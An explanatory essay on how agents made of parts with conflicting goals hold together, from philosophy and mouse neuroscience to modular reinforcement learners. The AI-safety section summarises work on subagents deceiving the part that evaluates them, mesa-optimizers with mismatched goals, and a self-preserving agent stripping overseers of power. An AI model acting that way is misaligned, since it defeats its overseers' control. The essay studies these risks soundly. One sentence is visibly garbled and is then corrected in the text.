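# How agents made of parts with conflicting goals hold together, in biology and in AI

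## What does it mean for the parts of an agent to have conflicting goals?

An agent is a system that acts to achieve goals. Animals and people are the standard examples, and firms and some computer programs are plausible ones. Many agents have parts that work towards different ends. Biologists, neuroscientists, decision theorists and philosophers have asked how such a system does one thing at a time, and whether it is one agent or several sharing a body.

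In the oldest and simplest case, an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty stands midway between food and water. Aristotle wondered whether a person in that position would stay stuck. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, and the puzzle became known as Buridan's ass. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea et al., 2023) tested it on mice, which did not get stuck.

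### The basic terms

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a working definition of an agent as an entity that can be distinguished within a larger system and that perceives, acts and pursues goals. This fairly states what most fields mean by the word. A goal is an outcome that the agent's behaviour tends to bring about, by a new route if something blocks the old one.

A subsystem is any part of the mouse that does a distinguishable job, such as a heart valve or the circuits that detect a shortage of water and push the animal to drink. A subagent is a subsystem that is well described as pursuing a goal of its own. The thirst circuits may be subagents, but the heart valves are not, because they let blood through in one direction and calling this their goal tells us nothing more about them.

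Subagents have conflicting goals when no available action is best for all of them. Conflict therefore depends on the available actions as much as on the subagents. If the mouse were offered a bowl of milk that satisfied its hunger and thirst as well as separate dishes of food and water would, the conflict would disappear, although nothing inside the mouse would have changed.

Arbitration is the process that turns competing demands into one action. It doesn't require an arbitrator, and even a coin toss would count. Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, in which subsystems send in "bids" for different actions and a strong bid suppresses its rivals. In his example, a diner's hunger wins every round until two velociraptors come in through the restaurant window.

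When no arbitration settles a conflict between parts, they block, undo or alternate with one another in a way that harms the whole. This is an uncoordinated conflict. A mouse is in this state if it sets off for the water, turns back halfway for the food and then turns again. The mouse also lacks coherence. A system is coherent when it acts so that no other available course would serve all of its goals better, and eating first and drinking afterwards would relieve both hunger and thirst better than pacing does. Coherence doesn't determine which need the mouse should meet first, and an agent can be coherent while its goals still conflict.

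Decision theorists represent goals with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes whose expected value an ideally rational agent maximises. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces the usual justification to von Neumann and Savage, whose theorems show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function. Thirst's utility function might assign 1 to water and 0 to food, and hunger's the reverse. Doubling all the numbers in either function, or adding ten to each, would not change the choices it implies, so hunger's 1 and thirst's 1 need not represent equal amounts of anything.

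Expected utility is used when outcomes are uncertain. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0. Choosing right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left has 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so an ideally rational mouse chooses right.

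Fitness is a different quantity, though people often confuse the two. It is the expected contribution of a gene or organism to later generations. An animal with an even chance of raising four young or none has a fitness, counted in young, of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. A gene on only one of a pair of chromosomes normally enters half of the young, so it can expect to leave one copy. If it entered nine in ten, it would leave 1.8 copies on average, but the animal's fitness would still be 2. The thirsty mouse's goal is to get water rather than to have descendants, but selection favours higher fitness whether or not anything in the animal represents it.

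### One action, one set of goals, one point of view

Whether an agent is unified can depend on whether we mean its actions, its goals or its point of view. Suppose three friends share a sailing boat with one rudder. Anna ranks the harbour first, the beach second and the island third. Ben ranks the beach first, the island second and the harbour third. Carla ranks the island first, the harbour second and the beach third. They settle each choice between two destinations by majority vote.

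The boat always has a single heading, so it has one course of action, but it doesn't have one consistent set of goals. The sailors prefer the harbour to the beach by two votes to one, the beach to the island by two to one, and the island to the harbour by two to one. Each sailor's own ranking is consistent, but no single ranking of the three places, and therefore no utility function, fits the group's choices. There are also three points of view aboard, and nobody on the boat sees or enjoys everything that the three sailors see and enjoy between them.

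Consistent goals would not give an agent a point of view in the sense of having experiences. A firm that sets every price to maximise profit may have one course of action and one utility function, but few people think it has experiences. "Point of view" can also mean a standpoint from which a system weighs reasons or has access to information. The firm arguably weighs reasons through its board, and its accounts give it a common stock of information, without the firm feeling anything.

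### From Plato's soul to the society of mind

In *The Republic*, Plato argues that the soul must have parts because its motives can conflict. Socrates considers a man who is thirsty but unwilling to drink, and concludes that an appetite drives the man to drink while a separate, rational principle forbids it. He compares the man to an archer, who may seem to push and pull the bow at once but in fact pushes with one hand and pulls with the other. From further cases of this sort, Socrates concludes that the soul has at least three distinct elements, as *Plato's Tripartite Theory of Motivation* (2010) sets out.

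The inference from two conflicting desires to two separate desirers is weak. Barry and Nally's *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV* opens with a 1966 passage in which Alasdair MacIntyre objects that a man can perfectly well have both desires, though he cannot satisfy both. If that is right, and it seems to be, then conflict shows only that a system has more than one goal, and we need further evidence to show that the goals belong to different parts.

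Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, presented a theory of the mind as an organised society of very simple, communicating "agents" in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977). He was developing the theory with Seymour Papert, and later turned it into a book, *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the *Prologue*, he promises to build a mind from little parts, "each mindless by itself". His use of "agent" can be confusing, because a Minsky agent can be as small as a subroutine, and most of them are subsystems rather than subagents.

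Minsky's larger "agencies" look more like subagents. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes a passage in which Minsky, bored and sleepy over a problem, imagines that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it, and the anger keeps him working. Minsky says his agency for Work exploited Anger to stop Sleep. He suggests that Work needs this indirect method because an agency that could simply switch Sleep off would soon wear out the body.

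Later models gave the parts goals in a stricter sense. George Ainslie describes a person's short-term and long-term "interests" as rivals. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* (Foxall, 2016) reviews the work of Don Ross, who models these interests as subagents with different utility functions or different degrees of patience. Ainslie and Ross want to explain why a person's preference can change merely because time passes. Suppose that a reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days has a present value of *A*/(1 + *kD*), with *k* = 1. If $50 is available in ten days and $100 in thirteen, the $50 is now worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the $100 is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the tenth day, the $50 is worth 50 and the $100 only 100/4 = 25, so the person now prefers the $50.

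The single formula already predicts the reversal without any subagents. The reversal can also be described as an impatient subagent overruling a patient one, and Ross links the two to different regions of the brain. But a model with two subagents has to predict something the formula doesn't, such as how the person's patience changes when one of those regions is unusually active.

Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, similarly argues that treating a person as one agent with beliefs and goals is a simplification that usually works, but that when it fails to predict what the person does, one has to look at the underlying details.

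### Can a part have a goal?

Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Hacker, a philosopher, think all this rests on a mistake about words. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of their 2003 book, *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", which means ascribing to a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole animal. In their view, a person needs a working brain to decide, believe or go for a walk, but the brain itself does none of these things. They consider claims that it does senseless rather than false, so no experiment could support them. On this view, the mouse, rather than its hunger, wants food, and the same mouse also wants water.

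These critics also object that explaining an intelligent agent by putting smaller intelligent agents inside it explains nothing, because the smaller agents need explaining too. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* presents this objection alongside the first.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered both objections. He argued that the same words can apply to a part without fallacy if the part behaves sufficiently like the whole. He also argued that there is no infinite regress if each agent is a team of less intelligent agents, and each of those is a team of even less intelligent ones, down to members whose tasks are so simple that a machine could do them and nobody needs to mention wanting or believing.

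The reply to the regress seems to me-free readers of both camps decisive enough, but the quarrel over words is less one-sided.

(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. It should read: "The reply to the regress is convincing, but the quarrel over words is less one-sided.")

Bennett and Hacker do allow psychological words to be used in a derivative, analogous or figurative sense, as *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) points out. "Subagent" can be used this way because it has an explicit definition, but certain inferences then no longer hold. For example, the thirst circuits seek water in the defined sense, but it does not follow that they feel thirsty.

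One can also accept that talk of subagents makes sense but object that it adds nothing to the explanation. Procrastination may require only that several motor programs can be active at once and that something selects among them. The only way to answer this objection is to show that the subagent account makes different predictions from this simpler one.

### A test by prediction

By Dennett's own standard, as summarised in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through three of his examples. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than assuming the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when cold" and the goal "keep the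 room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's Go-playing network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful for predicting its behaviour.

They then turned the idea into a calculation. A triangle moves about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. What they call a device follows rules that depend only on the square in front of it and its own last move. An agent heads for a balloon, with some mistakes. Let *M*<sub>d</sub> be the probability of the observed path if the triangle is a device, and *M*<sub>g</sub> the probability if it is an agent. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability that the triangle is an agent is *M*<sub>g</sub>/(*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>). The calculation favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one for a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps,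 and an agent by over 900 to one for a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon.

Another triangle moved towards one balloon but turned towards a different one before reaching it. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal, and treating it as an agent whose goal could change explained the path far better than either. So a system with conflicting goals can look like a mere mechanism to an observer who assumes it has only one goal. But we can't tell from the path whether one agent changed its goal or two subagents took turns.

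To test a part, one has to get at the part: stimulate it, silence it, or change what its output brings about. Kenton and colleagues build their definition of an agent on the last of these. Agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to plug a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe. Imagine, then, that activating a mouse's thirst circuits makes it lick the left-hand spout, where the water is, and that someone swaps the spouts. If the circuits merely trigger licking to the left, the mouse will go on licking to the left. If they pursue water, it will soon lick to the right. (The learning may happen elsewhere in the brain, in which case the subagent is larger than the thirst circuits.)

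A system can be more or less goal-directed. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. They score each prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices the system made. For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best goal-based prediction scores −0.50 and a coin toss scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese reaches the maximum, 0.69.

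Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such score is objective. The score measures how well a model fits a system, and the modeller has to decide whether the goal is this cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. They also note that when two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This difficulty applies directly to subagents. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the broader concern that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, and that boundaries are especially unclear when one system is inside another.

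These objections are strong against claims that the score reveals what a part really is, but weaker against using prediction to choose between two descriptions of the same part. Calling a part a "subagent" requires only the second use. The test is whether treating the part as goal-seeking predicts behaviour better than treating it as a passive mechanism, and both a part and the whole that contains it can pass.

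## Why would an agent have parts with conflicting goals?

A mouse's hunger and thirst circuits both die if the mouse dies, so natural selection on whole mice should favour circuits that cooperate. Effort they spend working against each other looks wasted. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes a simulated social network in which simple agents each maximise their own utility, and their conflicting interests generally prevent them from finding the arrangement with the highest total utility. An animal with a single decision process ought to do better than one whose parts have conflicting goals.

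Some internal conflict arises because certain genes can spread at the expense of the organism that carries them, but this doesn't explain conflict between parts that live or die together.

### Conflict in a system with one purpose

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) mathematically analysed decision-making structures, assuming that the whole structure serves a single purpose but works under "natural physiological limitations". They found that the best possible structure under these limits can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another. Selection that acts only on whole animals can therefore produce parts with opposed goals.

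An agent can need far less stored information if separate parts each pursue one goal, even when those goals conflict. Suppose a mouse's shortages of food and water each run from 0 to 9, and the mouse should always deal with the larger shortage first. A central process that stored the right action for every combination would need 100 entries. Alternatively, one circuit could read only the food shortage and push towards food with a force equal to the reading, while another did the same for water. Each circuit would need ten entries, and if the stronger push won, the mouse would do the right thing every time. With four needs, the central process would require 10,000 entries and the separate circuits 40 in total. The hunger circuit is "selfish" in that it pushes towards food even when the mouse is dying of thirst.

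A central process could do without a table by subtracting one reading from the other, but it would then have two inputs pushing in opposite directions, and it is hard to say whether it would be one decision-maker or two simple ones. The example is also unusually favorable to separate circuits. If the food were salty, the hunger circuit would not account for the thirst that eating caused, and the mouse would sometimes choose badly. Separate circuits would then be the better design only if the saving in wiring outweighed the mistakes.

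The 2006 result shows only that the best structure can contain conflicting agents. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the brains of mice or people are built this way. It also doesn't show that conflict itself is useful, since the benefit may come entirely from the design using few resources, with conflict as a side effect. And evolution might never find the best structure, even if one exists.

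In a follow-up, *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, Livnat and Pippenger (2008) modelled networks with many components. They showed that for almost all behavioural tasks, and for a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, the best possible decision-maker makes systematic mistakes, which are predictable, repeated mistakes that don't come from a lack of information. This weakens the common argument that internal conflict cannot be an adaptation because it makes animals behave irrationally. A predictable mistake is not evidence of bad design, though it isn't evidence of conflicting parts either.

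Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, studied a different constraint, the accumulation of harmful mutations. They compared two kinds of animal, each with three decision modules. In the modular animal, two modules each recommend an action, and the third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own. In the unitary animal, all three modules are connected directly, so a mutation in any of them changes what the animal does. If each module has one harmful mutation, at most one of the three affects the modular animal's behaviour. They proved that in a stable environment the modular population grows faster in the long run, even if its design saves no energy.

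They found that the modular design has a second advantage when the environment changes without the animals noticing. Conflict between the parts leads different animals to act differently, so a change that ruins some spares others. But the unitary design can respond more precisely to changes, and the modular one does better only if its own precision is above a critical level.

Much of this follows from the assumption that every mutation affects a unitary animal's behaviour. The advisers may disagree only because mutations have damaged one of them. The model is a good argument for separate modules, but a weaker one for giving them different goals.

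Limited information can also create conflict between parts. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2013) modelled a brain whose systems compete for limited resources, and where only each system knows how much its own task requires. A coordinator does best by capping what these systems can receive. But the model assumes that the systems compete, so it doesn't explain why they do.

### One learner or four

Researchers can test the value of separate goals by building agents with and without them. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) did this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Their simulated animal lived on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place, and could see only the nine squares around it. It had an internal level for each resource,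 which started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Each level rose when the animal stood on a square containing that resource and otherwise fell by 0.004 a step, so an animal that stayed near one resource would slowly run low on the others.

One version of the agent was a single neural network that learned from a combined reward for all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for one need only. Each network scored every possible move, and the agent usually made the move with the highest total. The two versions had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million, and Dulberg and colleagues set the weight on future rewards, a key setting, to the value that suited the single network best. They measured performance by adding up how far the four levels were from their targets and averaging this over the second half of a 30,000-step run.

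The two agents differed most in how much random exploration they needed. A learning agent normally has to make some random moves, or it may settle on the first tolerable strategy it finds. Both agents began with random moves and reduced them to 1 per cent over a period that the researchers varied from one step to 10,000. The single network did better when this period was longer. The four networks did at least as well as the best single networks, even when the period lasted only one step.

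Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the disagreements between the networks made the animal explore. When thirst is strongest, the water network steers the animal to places the food network would never have chosen, and the food network learns what is there.

Halfway through the run, they also tested how the agents coped with a shock by fixing one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The four networks kept the other three levels steady, but the single network's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

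The reward formula may explain part of this second result. The single network's reward was the fall in the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four deviations. For each small network, the formula reduces to the fall in the square of one deviation. If the water level moves from 2 away from its target to 1 away while the other levels are on target, both formulas give a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. If another level is instead fixed at 20, which is 15 away from its target, the water network still receives 3. The single network receives √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 0.03, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. A single network rewarded for the fall in the sum of the four squares would still have received 3, and might have recovered.

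The team's larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in varied environments. The modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better with changing environments. They also still performed well as the number of needs grew, as the team had predicted in 2022. Further analysis suggested that their robustness came from this exploration and from a more efficient representation of the world.

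Later work on learners of this kind has mostly discussed the design without testing it again. For example, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) credits a modular approach with solving the problem of regulating several needs at once, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the 2023 study as an extension of the theory to independent subagents.

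*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, from 2024, reports a related experiment in which agents had to navigate when their controls became three or four times as sensitive, or when something pushed them off course. Agents with less specialised modules formed less accurate internal beliefs and performed worse than the modular agent. But the experiment varied only how specialised the modules were and did not give them competing needs. The four networks may therefore have done well because they divided the work, whether or not their goals conflicted. Training the same four networks on a single shared reward would test this. If their advantage in exploration disappeared, it was probably due to their conflicting goals.

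### Could subagents arise by themselves?

The researchers built the modules into the agents in these experiments, so the agents' success doesn't show that evolution or training would produce modular agents. *Selection processes for subagents*, an online post that its author describes as rough thoughts, proposes five ways subagents might arise in a brain or a neural network. It suggests experiments but reports no results, so all five are conjectures, though some have indirect support.

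The need to act quickly may be one reason. An animal that meets a predator may have to fight or flee, depending on how strong the predator is. If the animal won't have time to plan after finding out, it could prepare both plans at once in separate circuits and then use the right one. This would favour separate planners only if the plans shared little computation and each was hard enough to require a search. The post suggests testing this by withholding the deciding fact from a neural network until its last layer, then checking whether two planners have formed in the earlier layers. Even separate planners might not have conflicting goals. Both could serve the animal's survival, and the one with the unsuitable plan could give way.

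The post also suggests that training finds small circuits more easily than large ones, because fewer parameters need to have the right values. Four small circuits with a switch between them might therefore be easier to find than one large circuit that handles four goals. If parameters were set at random, this would be true only if the large circuit needed more parameters than the four small ones together. For example, if each parameter had a one in ten chance of being right, the chance of getting four ten-parameter circuits would be 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is higher than for a single circuit of sixty parameters but lower than for one of thirty. But training doesn't set parameters at random, and it might find the small circuits one at a time.

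Whether small circuits are enough depends on the task. A comment on the post proposes finding the median of two combined sets of numbers, a task that can be made easier or harder for small circuits. For {1, 2, 3} and {11, 12, 13}, one circuit can find the largest number in the lower set (3), another can find the smallest in the upper set (11), and the median is halfway between them, at 7. The more the sets overlap, the more comparisons the network has to make between them, and the less useful separate circuits are.

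The idea that changing goals create subagents has more support. If an animal always has to find food but only sometimes has to hide from predators, adding a separate hiding system may be easier than rebuilding one system to do both. With separate systems, a mutation that damages one would also leave the other working. Bisin and Iantchev make this point about damage mathematically, and in the 2023 experiment, modular agents coped well with change. But both studies compared ready-made designs, so neither tested whether changing goals create subagents.

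A fourth idea is that brains acquire subagents by modelling other agents. Early humans had to predict how the members of a tribe would share food or settle a dispute, and the best way may have been to simulate each person's goals. If these simulations then influenced the brain's own decisions, the person might behave like a committee. It is doubtful that they would have this influence, since a chess player can work out what an opponent is trying to do without starting to want it. *Selection processes for subagents* itself leaves open when a model of somebody else's goals would become part of one's own goals.

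Finally, parts that check or attack one another's work may improve the result. Engineers use this method in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial examples, such as pictures, and another tries to tell them from real ones. Adversarial parts can therefore be useful when people design them, but training might not produce them on its own.

Another comment on the post explains conflicting goals without any special selection pressure. A whole future is too complicated to hold in mind, so a person evaluates thoughts about particular aspects of it. Moving abroad can be attractive as an adventure and unattractive as a separation from friends. This plausibly explains why limited minds have conflicting preferences, but as MacIntyre's objection to Plato suggests, a single agent could have both preferences.

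### Why designers might build parts at cross purposes

A designer could in principle avoid such conflicts by giving every part the same goal. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment*, published by MIRI, an institute that studies the theory of safe AI, gives three reasons why this is difficult: subgoals, pointers and search.

An agent often has to split a large task into smaller ones, each with its own goal. This already happens in robotics. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, a 2019 review, describes systems in which a high-level controller sets a goal for a low-level controller, which follows the goal and learns from it. The danger is that a subagent may pursue its own goal at the expense of the larger task. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that builds houses creates a subagent that cares only about stairs, and the subagent might use up the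 timber for the roof. It should care about stairs only as part of a house, but if that means it has to understand everything about houses, the agent has created a second house-builder and the task is no smaller.

A deadline and a fixed supply of timber would remove much of this danger. People write letters and cook meals, but they pursue neither goal without limit. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may be manageable when people design the subsystem or the agent sets the subgoal explicitly.

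"Pointers" are how a part's smaller goal refers back to the goal of the whole. Because the part can't hold the whole goal, the larger system has to judge its work by some simpler measure, and the part may learn to satisfy that measure by convincing the rest of the system that it has done its task instead of doing it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that seeks accurate beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to deceive the first part than to improve the world. They admit that treating the two as separate agents is unrealistic, but conclude that a design shouldn't depend on its parts remaining equally powerful. Generative adversarial networks, for example, can fail when one network becomes too strong for the other to get a useful training signal.

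Of the reasons an agent might have parts with conflicting goals, Demski and Garrabrant find search the hardest to deal with. When engineers don't know how to write a program, they often have a computer search through many possible programs for one that performs well. The program it finds may itself pursue a goal. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a "mesa-optimizer", meaning an optimiser found by another optimiser. Its goal only has to match the original one in the cases that the search checked. For example, a search for something that makes pizza might find a system whose goal is to knead dough, which would work well until someone supplied ready-made bases. Their real-world example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced animals that want many other things.

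Demski and Garrabrant use a simplified case to show why testing might not catch such systems. Suppose we need a program that prints only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and we can run the program but can't understand its code. Some programs print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. Let *BB*(*L*) be the longest time that any program of length *L* runs before its first 0, excluding programs that never print one. To be certain that a program of this length is safe, we would have to watch it for *BB*(*L*) steps, which grows faster than any computable function of *L*. Averaging over programs doesn't help, because there are only exponentially many of them, and *BB*(*L*) divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function.

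The argument gives a sound reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't show that dangerous exceptions are common. It considers the worst case among all possible programs, and assumes that programs have unlimited memory and that we can't look inside them. Demski and Garrabrant note that the problem would be easy if we could examine and understand the code.

Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) treats these dangers as one case of "intrasystem goal conflict", which occurs when the interests of subsystems clash and this distorts the working of the whole. By this definition, a mouse that sensibly eats first and drinks afterwards has no intrasystem goal conflict, even though its hunger and thirst have conflicting goals. A system without such conflict has "unity of purpose", meaning that its goals are aligned at every level of its organisation.

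Hendrycks compares the loss of unity to a political coup. An AI agent may give parts of its goal to subagents, which then take over and replace the goal with their own. The people in charge could therefore specify a goal correctly and still have the system pursue a different one. He sees the same danger in teams of people and AI agents, where an agent that seeks to preserve itself might try to remove others' power over it.

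His evidence comes from other kinds of system. Some gut bacteria help their host in normal conditions but multiply at its expense after a course of antibiotics. At OpenAI, a power struggle in 2017 led to Elon Musk's departure, disagreements in 2020 led some employees to leave and found Anthropic, and in 2023 the board tried to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. These cases show that useful parts can turn against a whole when circumstances change, but not how often AI subagents would do so. For a coup, the stair-builder would need some way to get hold of the timber as well as a different goal, and the house-builder would have to fail to notice or be unable to stop it.

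## How do competing drives end in one action?

Subagents with conflicting goals share a body that can usually do only one thing at a time. A mouse has one tongue, so it can't lick a food spout and a water spout at once. Most research on motivation avoids this problem because experimenters often give an animal only one goal, as *Need-based prioritization of behavior* points out.

### Hungry and thirsty mice

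To create a conflict between drives, Richman and colleagues kept mice short of both food and water. They held each mouse's head still and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. One gave water and the other gave liquid food, salted so that it would do little to quench thirst. Every few seconds the mouse smelled one of two odours. The first meant that both spouts were ready, and the mouse's first lick determined which reward it got, a drop of about five microlitres. The second, used on a third of the trials, meant that neither spout would give anything. Fifteen mice completed 22 sessions. Each session lasted hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough of both rewards.

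The mice took the same reward, food or water, many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time. The lengths of these bouts fitted a process in which every choice has about a 6.1 per cent chance of being the last in its bout, so the average bout was about 16 choices long. The mice did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, serve the larger need until the two were equal and then alternate regularly, or choose at random every time.

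The greater a mouse's thirst relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But its last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did, and the chance of repeating that choice generally stayed above 80 per cent even as the other need became larger. The researchers measured a mouse's thirst at each moment by how much water it went on to drink before the session ended. This measure is reasonable, but a mouse that lost interest in water for some other reason would count as not thirsty.

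Freely moving mice, which had to run across a chamber to trigger and collect each reward, also chose in bouts. The restrained mice chose in bouts even though they had no distance to cover, so saving travel effort can't be the whole reason.

The team also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in seven mice, along four tracks through the brain. They looked at the second before each odour, when the mouse couldn't know what was coming or when. About 20 per cent of the neurons already carried information about the mouse's next choice. These neurons were spread over many regions, but those in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information than those in the cortex. The team could predict the next choice with high accuracy from the combined activity. The predictions were equally accurate after trials without a reward, so the activity did not only reflect the last reward. They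 became less accurate just before a switch.

The team then used light to activate thirst neurons in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Sometimes the mice switched to water and kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the light went off, and sometimes they kept taking food. The same stimulation could have different results in the same animal, which would be surprising if the brain simply compared the two needs and acted on the stronger one.

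### Why noise breaks the deadlock

Richman and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the state of the brain moves like a ball over ground with three hollows, one for seeking water, one for seeking food and one for everything else. Thirst deepens the first hollow and hunger the second, and each becomes shallower as the mouse drinks or eats. When an odour arrives, the mouse seeks water, food or neither, depending on which hollow the ball is in.

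The height of the ground at position *x* is

*U*(*x*) = −log[*sT*Φ<sub>w</sub>(*x*) + *sH*Φ<sub>f</sub>(*x*) + Φ<sub>o</sub>(*x*)].

Here *T* is thirst, *H* is hunger, and *s* sets their weight relative to all other needs. Each Φ is a bell-shaped curve centred on water, food or other needs, and the minus sign turns the peaks into hollows. In each short time step d*t*, the ball moves from *x* to

*x* − *g*∇*U*(*x*)d*t* + *n*√d*t* ε,

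where ∇*U* is the slope of the ground and ε is a random number in each direction, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second term rolls the ball downhill with strength *g*, and the third jostles it with strength *n*.

Suppose that hunger and thirst are equal and the ball lies exactly midway between food and water. In the team's simulations, the water and food hollows are centred 7.5 units either side of this midpoint, and each bell curve has a variance of 20. If we ignore the third hollow, then when the ball is *y* units from the midpoint towards water, the downhill push towards water is (7.5/20)tanh(7.5*y*/20) − *y*/20. At the midpoint the push is 0, so without noise the ball would stay there, like Buridan's ass. One unit closer to water, the push is 0.134 − 0.05, or about 0.08, towards water, and one unit closer to food it is equally strong towards food. The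 midpoint is therefore the top of a ridge, and the slightest noise sends the ball down one side.

Noise also ends bouts by occasionally carrying the ball back over the ridge. The rate of crossing falls exponentially with the height of the ridge divided by *n*². If the rate is ω in both directions, the chance that a mouse is on the other side after *t* seconds is ½(1 − e<sup>−2ω*t*</sup>). With ω = 0.01 per second, this is 9 per cent after ten seconds and 35 per cent after a minute. The model therefore predicts that a mouse will switch more often the longer it has to wait between choices, even if its needs stay the same, and the mice did so. On this model, the donkey in the old puzzle would already favour one option before being offered the hay, and might switch if it had to wait.

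Too much noise would make the animal switch constantly between food and water, and too little would keep it at one long after it needed the other more. Richman and colleagues speculate that similar imbalances could contribute to disorganised behaviour in schizophrenia and repetitive behaviour in autism, but an experiment on thirsty mice gives little support for this.

The best evidence for the model is that it predicted how neural activity would change around a switch, even though the team had fitted its three adjustable numbers only to the mice's choices. It did less well with the light experiment, where the team had to multiply the slope term by a further 3.3 to match the data. The team found no region that controls switching, and the recordings fitted switches driven by noise better than ones forced from outside, though the probes reached only a small part of the brain. The model also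 does not specify which connections between neurons produce the hollows.

### How one drive shuts out another

The hollows could come from drives that inhibit each other. Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022), in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, simulated an animal with two needs and a group of neurons for each. A shortage excites the group for that need, and each group inhibits the other.

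A simplified version shows why this produces bouts. In it, each drive's activity equals its shortage minus twice its rival's activity, or zero if the result is negative. If hunger is 5, thirst is 4 and the animal is already eating, hunger's activity is 5 and thirst's is zero, because 4 − 10 is negative. When eating has reduced hunger to 3, thirst is the greater need but is still inactive. Thirst becomes active only when hunger falls below 2, and it then suppresses hunger. The same starting needs would have kept the animal drinking if it had already been drinking, because 5 − 8 is also negative.

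In the full simulation, the neurons in each group also excite one another, so the winning drive can stay active after the animal has met the need. Guerrero Rosado and colleagues therefore added a reset that briefly inhibits both groups once the need is met. They suggest that part of the hypothalamus does this in real brains, which is plausible but untested.

Direct evidence from mice shows that one drive can suppress another. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated a pathway that carries pain signals from the brainstem to a region that helps control feeding. The mice then ate much less often and were less willing to work for food. The neurons in this pathway are distinct from neighbouring ones that signal danger, so fear is a less likely explanation.

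Hunger can also suppress pain. In *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, Wright, Li and colleagues (2014) gave 14 people painful laser pulses, once after an overnight fast and once after a large breakfast. They rated the pain lower when they were hungry, but only at first, and the sample was small. *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain* links the dampening of inflammatory pain during hunger to a signalling molecule, neuropeptide Y. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* reports that the same molecule increases hunger and reduces anxiety, and argues that a starving animal must become less fearful to look for food in dangerous places.

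In these cases, the losing drive is weakened before the drives compete to control movement. A hungry person who feels less pain doesn't have to override the full pain in order to eat.

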